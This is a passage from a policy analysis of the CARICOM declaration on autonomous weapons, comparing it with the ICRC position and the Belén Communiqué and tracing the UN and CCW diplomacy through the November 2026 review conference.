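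Suppose the Trinidadian police buy the same kind of drone and send it after the gang. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law allows them to use force only if it is necessary, a last resort and proportionate to the threat. Docherty doubted that an autonomous weapon could meet any part of this test. A drone cannot talk a frightened suspect into putting down a gun, as an officer might, and people would be less likely to surrender to it. Holding someone responsible afterwards would also be difficult, because a court might think it unfair to convict an operator who could not predict whom the drone would kill.

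A CCW protocol confined to armed conflict would not cover this police operation. The Geneva process was therefore poorly placed to meet one of the declaration's requests, even if every party had agreed to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots' *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) similarly calls for action under human rights law as well as humanitarian law, on the ground that autonomy in weapons will also affect policing and border control.

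States could write a broader treaty. The convention on anti-personnel mines, which Orr had held up as an example, forbids its parties to use the mines under any circumstances, including in peacetime. It also requires them to prevent and punish forbidden acts by people under their jurisdiction. A treaty on autonomous weapons with the same two features would apply to the police, and would require Trinidad and Tobago to have laws that allow it to prosecute the gang for possessing the drone before anyone used it.

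Docherty also argued that treaties can influence armed groups indirectly, by stigmatising the worst weapons. This is plausible for a rebel movement that hopes to govern and wants foreign recognition, but much less so for a gang, which has little international reputation to protect and may find a weapon useful because people fear it.

### Comparison with the ICRC and the Belén Communiqué

The governments in Port of Spain were more specific than those in Costa Rica, which had not specified which weapons to prohibit. *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons*, in The Costa Rica News, summarizes the Belén Communiqué in detail. According to this summary, the communiqué is mainly about international peace, war and individual accountability. Scoop quotes the states as also wanting to prevent the "social and humanitarian impact" of autonomy in weapons, but the summary does not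 mention gangs or police.

| | ICRC, as presented by Orr | Belén Communiqué | CARICOM declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | Unpredictable weapons; weapons designed or used to target people | Called for, but not specified | Unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons without meaningful human control; weapons designed or used against people |
| Regulations | Military objects only, no civilians present, limits on area, duration and scale, human supervision | Called for, but not specified | Called for on all other autonomous weapons, without detail |
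| Non-state actors | Not mentioned | Not among the reported points | Treaty should take account of diversion to them |
| Policing | Not mentioned; the speech concerned armed conflict | Not among the reported points, though the text cites human rights law | Treaty should take account of law enforcement and border security |
| Forum | None named in the speech | CCW and other multilateral forums | UN General Assembly and other inclusive forums |

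The CARICOM states essentially adopted the ICRC's position on prohibitions. They added the issues of crime, policing and border security, where their text is vaguest. Either a detailed chapter on diversion or one sentence in a preamble would satisfy the declaration's phrase "takes into consideration".

### Who adopted it, and what it binds them to

Wallace, Jamaica's ambassador to the UN, told the First Committee that "States adopted" the declaration at the conference. Richards says the conference delegates adopted it, and ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region, says CARICOM did. All three descriptions can be true if the delegates were acting for their governments, but none shows that the heads of government approved the text.

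By contrast, the April 2023 crime declaration on guns, published by SKNIS, opens with "We the Heads of Government". The officials CARICOM photographed in September displaying the newly adopted autonomous weapons declaration were Renuka Sagramsingh-Sooklal, a minister in the Trinidadian attorney general's office, and Grenada's ambassador to the UN. Wallace attributed the April text on crime and violence to the heads of government, but did not mention them in connection with autonomous weapons in the same speech. Their absence from these accounts is noticeable because the July workshop had recommended that they adopt a declaration, but it does not rule out a later endorsement.

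Such an endorsement would have added political weight without making the declaration a treaty. A state takes on treaty obligations by consenting to be bound, usually through signature and ratification, whereas the delegates in Port of Spain adopted a policy statement containing resolutions, encouragement and appeals to others. A CARICOM government could have bought an autonomous weapon the following week without breaking any legal obligation under the declaration, because it had promised to support a treaty but had not agreed to act as if one already existed. CARICOM still sees value in non-binding texts, which Wallace said had been "of tremendous assistance" against the illicit arms trade.

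The sources differ on how strongly the governments called for a treaty. CARICOM's press release has a headline about "urgent negotiation" and quotes a call for the "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots and Richards quote the states as resolving to "encourage the pursuit" of one. The two phrases may come from different clauses of the declaration. If only one is accurate, it is more likely to be "encourage the pursuit", because Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty and had good reason to quote the word "urgent" if it was in that sentence. In that case, CARICOM's press officers may have taken "urgent" from the Belén Communiqué.

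The difference affects the tone more than the commitment. States can "encourage" a negotiation without taking part in it, but elsewhere in the declaration they promise to "collaborate on endeavours aimed at negotiating" a treaty and to give its creation priority. No quoted passage contains a deadline. The press release mentions the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026, but only as background. In November 2026, the states meeting in Geneva agreed to further talks but made no firm commitment to regulate the weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

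## From Port of Spain to the Geneva review conference, 2023 to 2026

### CARICOM's announcement in New York

On 2 October 2023, less than a month after the conference, Brian Wallace of Jamaica told the First Committee about the declaration on behalf of all 14 CARICOM members of the UN. He said the members were "proud to announce" that they were joining the effort to negotiate a binding treaty that "prohibits unpredictable or uncontrollable autonomous weapons systems".

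That is only one of the declaration's two bans. Wallace did not mention the other, on autonomous weapons that target people, which armed forces would probably find harder to accept. The ban he announced would allow a predictable, controllable drone that hunts enemy soldiers, which the declaration would prohibit. He also left out digital dehumanisation, discrimination, policing and border control. The omissions probably do not reflect a change of policy, since his speech covered everything from ammunition to nuclear weapons, and he did say the treaty should contain "prohibitions and regulations". But a diplomat who knew the declaration only from this speech would have underestimated how strict CARICOM's position was.

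Wallace was more explicit about crime than the published extracts from the declaration. The extracts refer to armed groups, criminals and terrorists, while Wallace spoke of autonomous weapons spreading to "criminal groups, gangs and terrorists". He also said the new weapons raised questions about whether existing rules were sufficient.

Wallace acknowledged the "important work" done in the CCW but wanted a broader and more inclusive discussion. He did not ask the General Assembly to open negotiations. Elsewhere in the speech, he praised the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in which CARICOM states had played a leading role, and said that the "unfortunate paralysis" of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty showed why the newer treaty mattered. States had negotiated the nuclear ban in 2017 at a conference convened by the General Assembly, without the nuclear powers. Wallace did not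 draw the comparison with autonomous weapons, but the ban is a close precedent for negotiating a treaty on them through the General Assembly. It also shows the weakness of that approach, because no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban.

### Meetings in other regions

The Port of Spain conference was one of six intergovernmental meetings on autonomous weapons that governments held outside the UN in 15 months.

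| Meeting | Date | Participants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| San José (Belén de Heredia) | February 2023 | Latin America and the Caribbean | Joint communiqué |
| Luxembourg | April 2023 | Mainly European governments and experts | No joint declaration |
| Port of Spain | September 2023 | CARICOM | Joint declaration |
| Manila | December 2023 | Indo-Pacific states | No joint declaration |
| Freetown | April 2024 | ECOWAS, the West African economic community | Joint communiqué |
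| Vienna | April 2024 | States from all regions | Summary by Austria as chair |

A joint text would have been much harder to write in the Indo-Pacific than in CARICOM or ECOWAS, which are standing organisations whose members are used to taking common positions. The Indo-Pacific has no equivalent body, and its governments include both India, which resists a treaty, and the Philippines, which hosted the Manila meeting and supports one.

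In May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) singled out three regional declarations as especially strong, the 2023 declarations of the Latin American and Caribbean conference and CARICOM, and that of ECOWAS. It praised countries of the Global South for identifying the specific ways autonomous weapons would affect them. The CARICOM declaration fits that description well because it discusses gangs and border security.

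The Vienna conference, called "Humanity at the Crossroads", was the largest of the six. Stop Killer Robots considered it a major moment that showed strong political will. But a chair's summary commits governments to less than a text they adopt themselves, because the chair can describe the majority's view without every delegation accepting the wording.

### Four General Assembly resolutions

In autumn 2023 the General Assembly also took up its first resolution devoted to autonomous weapons. Austria led the drafting. The First Committee adopted it on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the weapons and report back. According to the United Nations record, one delegation said it opposed any legally binding instrument and any moratorium on developing or using the weapons or the technologies behind them.

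A year later the committee voted by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, to hold informal consultations in New York. On 6 November 2025 it adopted a third resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) explains that the resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete their draft elements "with a view to future negotiation". The resolution also noted the Secretary-General's calls for treaty negotiations and warned of proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", one of CARICOM's main concerns. The title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates that support rose to 163 states in 2026.

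These majorities do not necessarily show support for a treaty. None of the first three resolutions opened negotiations, so a government could vote for all of them and still prefer voluntary guidelines. Stop Killer Robots called the 2025 text "a modest approach" and complained that it did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiating. The states also declined to schedule another round of consultations and only encouraged "further exchanges", without saying where or in what form.

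Co-sponsoring a resolution is a clearer sign of support than voting for it. In 2025, 30 states joined Austria in sponsoring the resolution. Twelve of the 31 sponsors were Latin American or Caribbean countries, including Barbados and Trinidad and Tobago. Stop Killer Robots had asked Caribbean governments in 2023 to co-sponsor, and only these two of CARICOM's 14 UN members did so. Barbados's sponsorship is the more surprising, because its delegation had been guarded in Port of Spain.

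### The New York consultations of May 2025

The consultations took place at UN headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025. They were meant to broaden the discussion beyond what the expert group had covered in Geneva and to let delegations not represented there learn and take part, which fit the Caribbean's situation almost exactly. Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) judged that they achieved both aims, with at least 96 states participating. Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation and favours a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that many of the states called for one.

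Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists no CARICOM member among the speakers. The last session before the closing was about regional and global conferences. Costa Rica, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria, which had each hosted one, spoke in it, as did Chile, Zimbabwe and Kiribati, but nobody is listed as speaking for CARICOM about Port of Spain. The session on security, which included a briefing by an official of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, was also an obvious place to make the Caribbean argument about gangs.

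Caribbean diplomats may have attended without speaking. A shortage of staff could only partly explain their silence. Most CARICOM members have missions in New York, and Kiribati, a Pacific island state with far fewer people than Jamaica or Trinidad and Tobago, spoke in three sessions. CARICOM could also have chosen one delegate to speak for all 14 members, as it does in the First Committee. The governments had promised in the declaration to maintain a unified stance "across all pertinent platforms", and this was the first General Assembly meeting devoted to autonomous weapons.

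Maritza Chan of Costa Rica spoke at the opening in Port of Spain and again at the high-level opening in New York, by which time she was chair of the First Committee.

### What CARICOM said in 2025

In the First Committee's general debate in autumn 2025, CARICOM said that it "strongly supports" efforts to establish clear norms and a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and it recalled the 2023 declaration by name. Sponsors of regional declarations fairly often stop mentioning them in speeches after a year, so this is evidence of some commitment.

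The 2025 statement, however, summarized the declaration differently. It said the region had affirmed that autonomous weapons must remain under meaningful human control and operate in accordance with humanitarian law. It omitted both bans, so a reader would not learn that CARICOM wanted to outlaw any weapons. The states that oppose a treaty already accept that humanitarian law applies.

The passage on autonomous weapons also no longer included the argument about crime. In 2023, Caribbean officials had said these weapons threatened the region directly, through gangs. In 2025, CARICOM described itself as "far from the battlefields where such systems may first be deployed" and said its stake was in a stable global order based on legal and moral standards. It added that small states rely heavily on international law.

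This argument is more cautious and perhaps better. Nobody at Port of Spain had presented a Caribbean case of an autonomous weapon in criminal hands, and small states do benefit when larger ones obey rules. But almost any small state could make the same argument, while the Caribbean's contribution to the debate had been the point about diversion. CARICOM discussed illegal guns, gangs and diversion at length elsewhere in the same statement, but did not connect them to autonomous weapons.

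The statement also covered the wider military use of AI, including systems that help commanders make decisions. CARICOM warned that, without specific rules, armed forces already using AI were shaping norms on the use of force through their practice. It welcomed a 2024 General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain.

Later in the same session, Kenrick Williams of Belize spoke for CARICOM about the UN's disarmament institutions. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2025) lists a statement by Belize for CARICOM on 28 October. In CARICOM's *First Committee* statement on that topic, Williams said that autonomous systems, AI, cyber capabilities and space technology should serve peaceful purposes, but he did not mention the declaration or a treaty on autonomous weapons. His topic largely explains these omissions. He also asked for more money for training so that small states could "participate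 meaningfully" in disarmament, repeating one of the declaration's practical requests.

### Trinidad and Tobago joins the CCW

The clearest national result was Trinidad and Tobago's accession to the CCW, deposited on 29 July 2024. It came out of the July 2023 workshop, where officials had encouraged Caribbean states to join. That November, the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the UN Convention* (2024) welcomed Trinidad and Tobago as the newest party. The accession gave CARICOM a fifth state able to block decisions in the CCW, which works by consensus.

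The workshop may not have been the only cause of Trinidad and Tobago joining the CCW, because the country had hosted both 2023 meetings and had its own reasons to be consistent. Autonomous weapons were also not its only concern in joining. On the same day, it accepted the CCW's fifth protocol, which covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war (United Nations, *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War*, 2024). The protocol took effect for the country on 29 January 2025.

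It also accepted a 2001 amendment to the convention's first article, effective the same date, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to Article I of the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* (2024). The convention originally covered wars between states. The amendment extended it to civil wars but expressly excluded riots, "isolated and sporadic acts of violence" and similar disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. Most gang violence, which is a problem in the Caribbean, belongs in that category. The parties can give a new protocol a different scope, so a protocol on autonomous weapons could still cover gangs and police, but a party would have to ask for this in the negotiations and persuade every other party to accept it.

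Armour proposed a national law in 2023, and Sanders wanted every Caribbean state to ban imports of autonomous weapons. When CARICOM described the region's security measures in a speech to the First Committee in 2025, it mentioned no such law. It reported that IMPACS was updating its cybercrime plan to include provisions on AI, and that Trinidad and Tobago had hosted training on small arms. An import ban would have been worth mentioning, though the speech was not a complete list of Caribbean legislation.

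### The road to the review conference

While the General Assembly passed resolutions, the CCW's expert group worked on a draft text. The CCW's parties had instructed the group in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed supporters of a treaty and supporters of guidelines to work on the same draft. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 and revised the draft, known as the rolling text, after each round of comments.

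Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes growing support for negotiating on this basis. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft sufficient and were ready to start negotiations within the CCW. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the number had reached 76 by September 2026, including 70 parties to the convention. A United Nations transcript shows that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September and that in den Bosch presented it to the committee preparing the review conference.

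The United States and Russia pressed for weaker language before the September report was agreed by consensus, and Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law, described the result as heavily watered down. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), is the most detailed account of what followed in November. Much of it concerns closed meetings, and he relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

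### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, and more than 120 states attended. In a video message, Guterres asked them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). He had set 2026 as his deadline and was to leave office at the end of the year.

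Seven countries, none of them CARICOM members, had proposed negotiations beforehand: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Three of them were European Union members. The three Latin American sponsors had all supported the Belén Communiqué, if the count of 33 endorsers is right. Panama had also endorsed the US declaration on responsible military AI, so its government evidently saw no contradiction between voluntary guidelines and a treaty.

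The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold reports that a clear majority supported it early in the week, and that a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count at the midpoint of the conference. Even if a few of the 98 were only open to a treaty, supporters would have comfortably won a vote under the General Assembly's rules.

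Under the CCW's rules they had to win over Russia and the United States. Russia had already blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening, according to Løvold, delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the operative parts of the proposal. Some wanted to "consider and formulate" instead of negotiating, and to produce an "instrument or instruments" instead of a protocol. Another draft sentence, close to the sceptics' long-standing position, said the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

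On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework convention with protocols attached. That night the treaty's supporters accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, and then gave up the presumption that it would be a protocol. At about two in the morning on Saturday the draft still said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

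The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 but left its legal force undecided. It could become a binding protocol only if a later CCW meeting agrees, which gives Russia, the United States and every other party another chance to object.

The loss of "negotiate" from the Geneva mandate may matter less than campaigners feared. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, in a resolution that Russia itself had sponsored, and that committee produced a treaty. But its mandate named a convention as the goal, whereas the Geneva mandate names only an "instrument" and no longer specifies that it should prohibit anything. These are more serious losses by the standard of the CARICOM declaration, in which Caribbean governments asked for a binding treaty with two specific bans.

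Responsibility for the outcome is harder to divide. Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally in his title and says both weakened the text during the week, but the final objections he reports came from Russia. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction but noted that the United States also wanted fewer limits on developing such weapons. Because any one party can block a decision, the United States did not need to object as long as Russia did, and its silence on the last night would not show that it was willing to negotiate.

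Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it might fall short. She wanted states to start work the following Monday on the strongest possible instrument. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

The published accounts contain little about Caribbean states. Neither AP nor Løvold mentions a Caribbean delegation, although journalists rarely report on small delegations. The Jamaica Gleaner printed AP's story without comment from any Jamaican official, three years after Jamaica announced the declaration in New York.

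### A route around the consensus rule

Article 8 of the CCW allows a negotiating conference to be called without consensus, and this route would suit the Caribbean better than the expert group did. Stop Killer Robots (2026) drew attention to it in August 2026. Any party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65 of the 128) agrees, he must convene a conference open to every state, including non-parties. Caribbean states that never joined the CCW could take part in the negotiations, although their support would not count towards the 65.

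The 70 parties that favoured negotiations in September would be enough, five more than needed. But they had favoured negotiations inside the CCW with the military powers present, and some might not want to start without those powers. If a few parties dropped out, the five CARICOM parties could determine whether there was still a majority. Even then, the article has no provision for adopting the protocol itself by majority, so Russia could attend the conference and insist on consensus there too.
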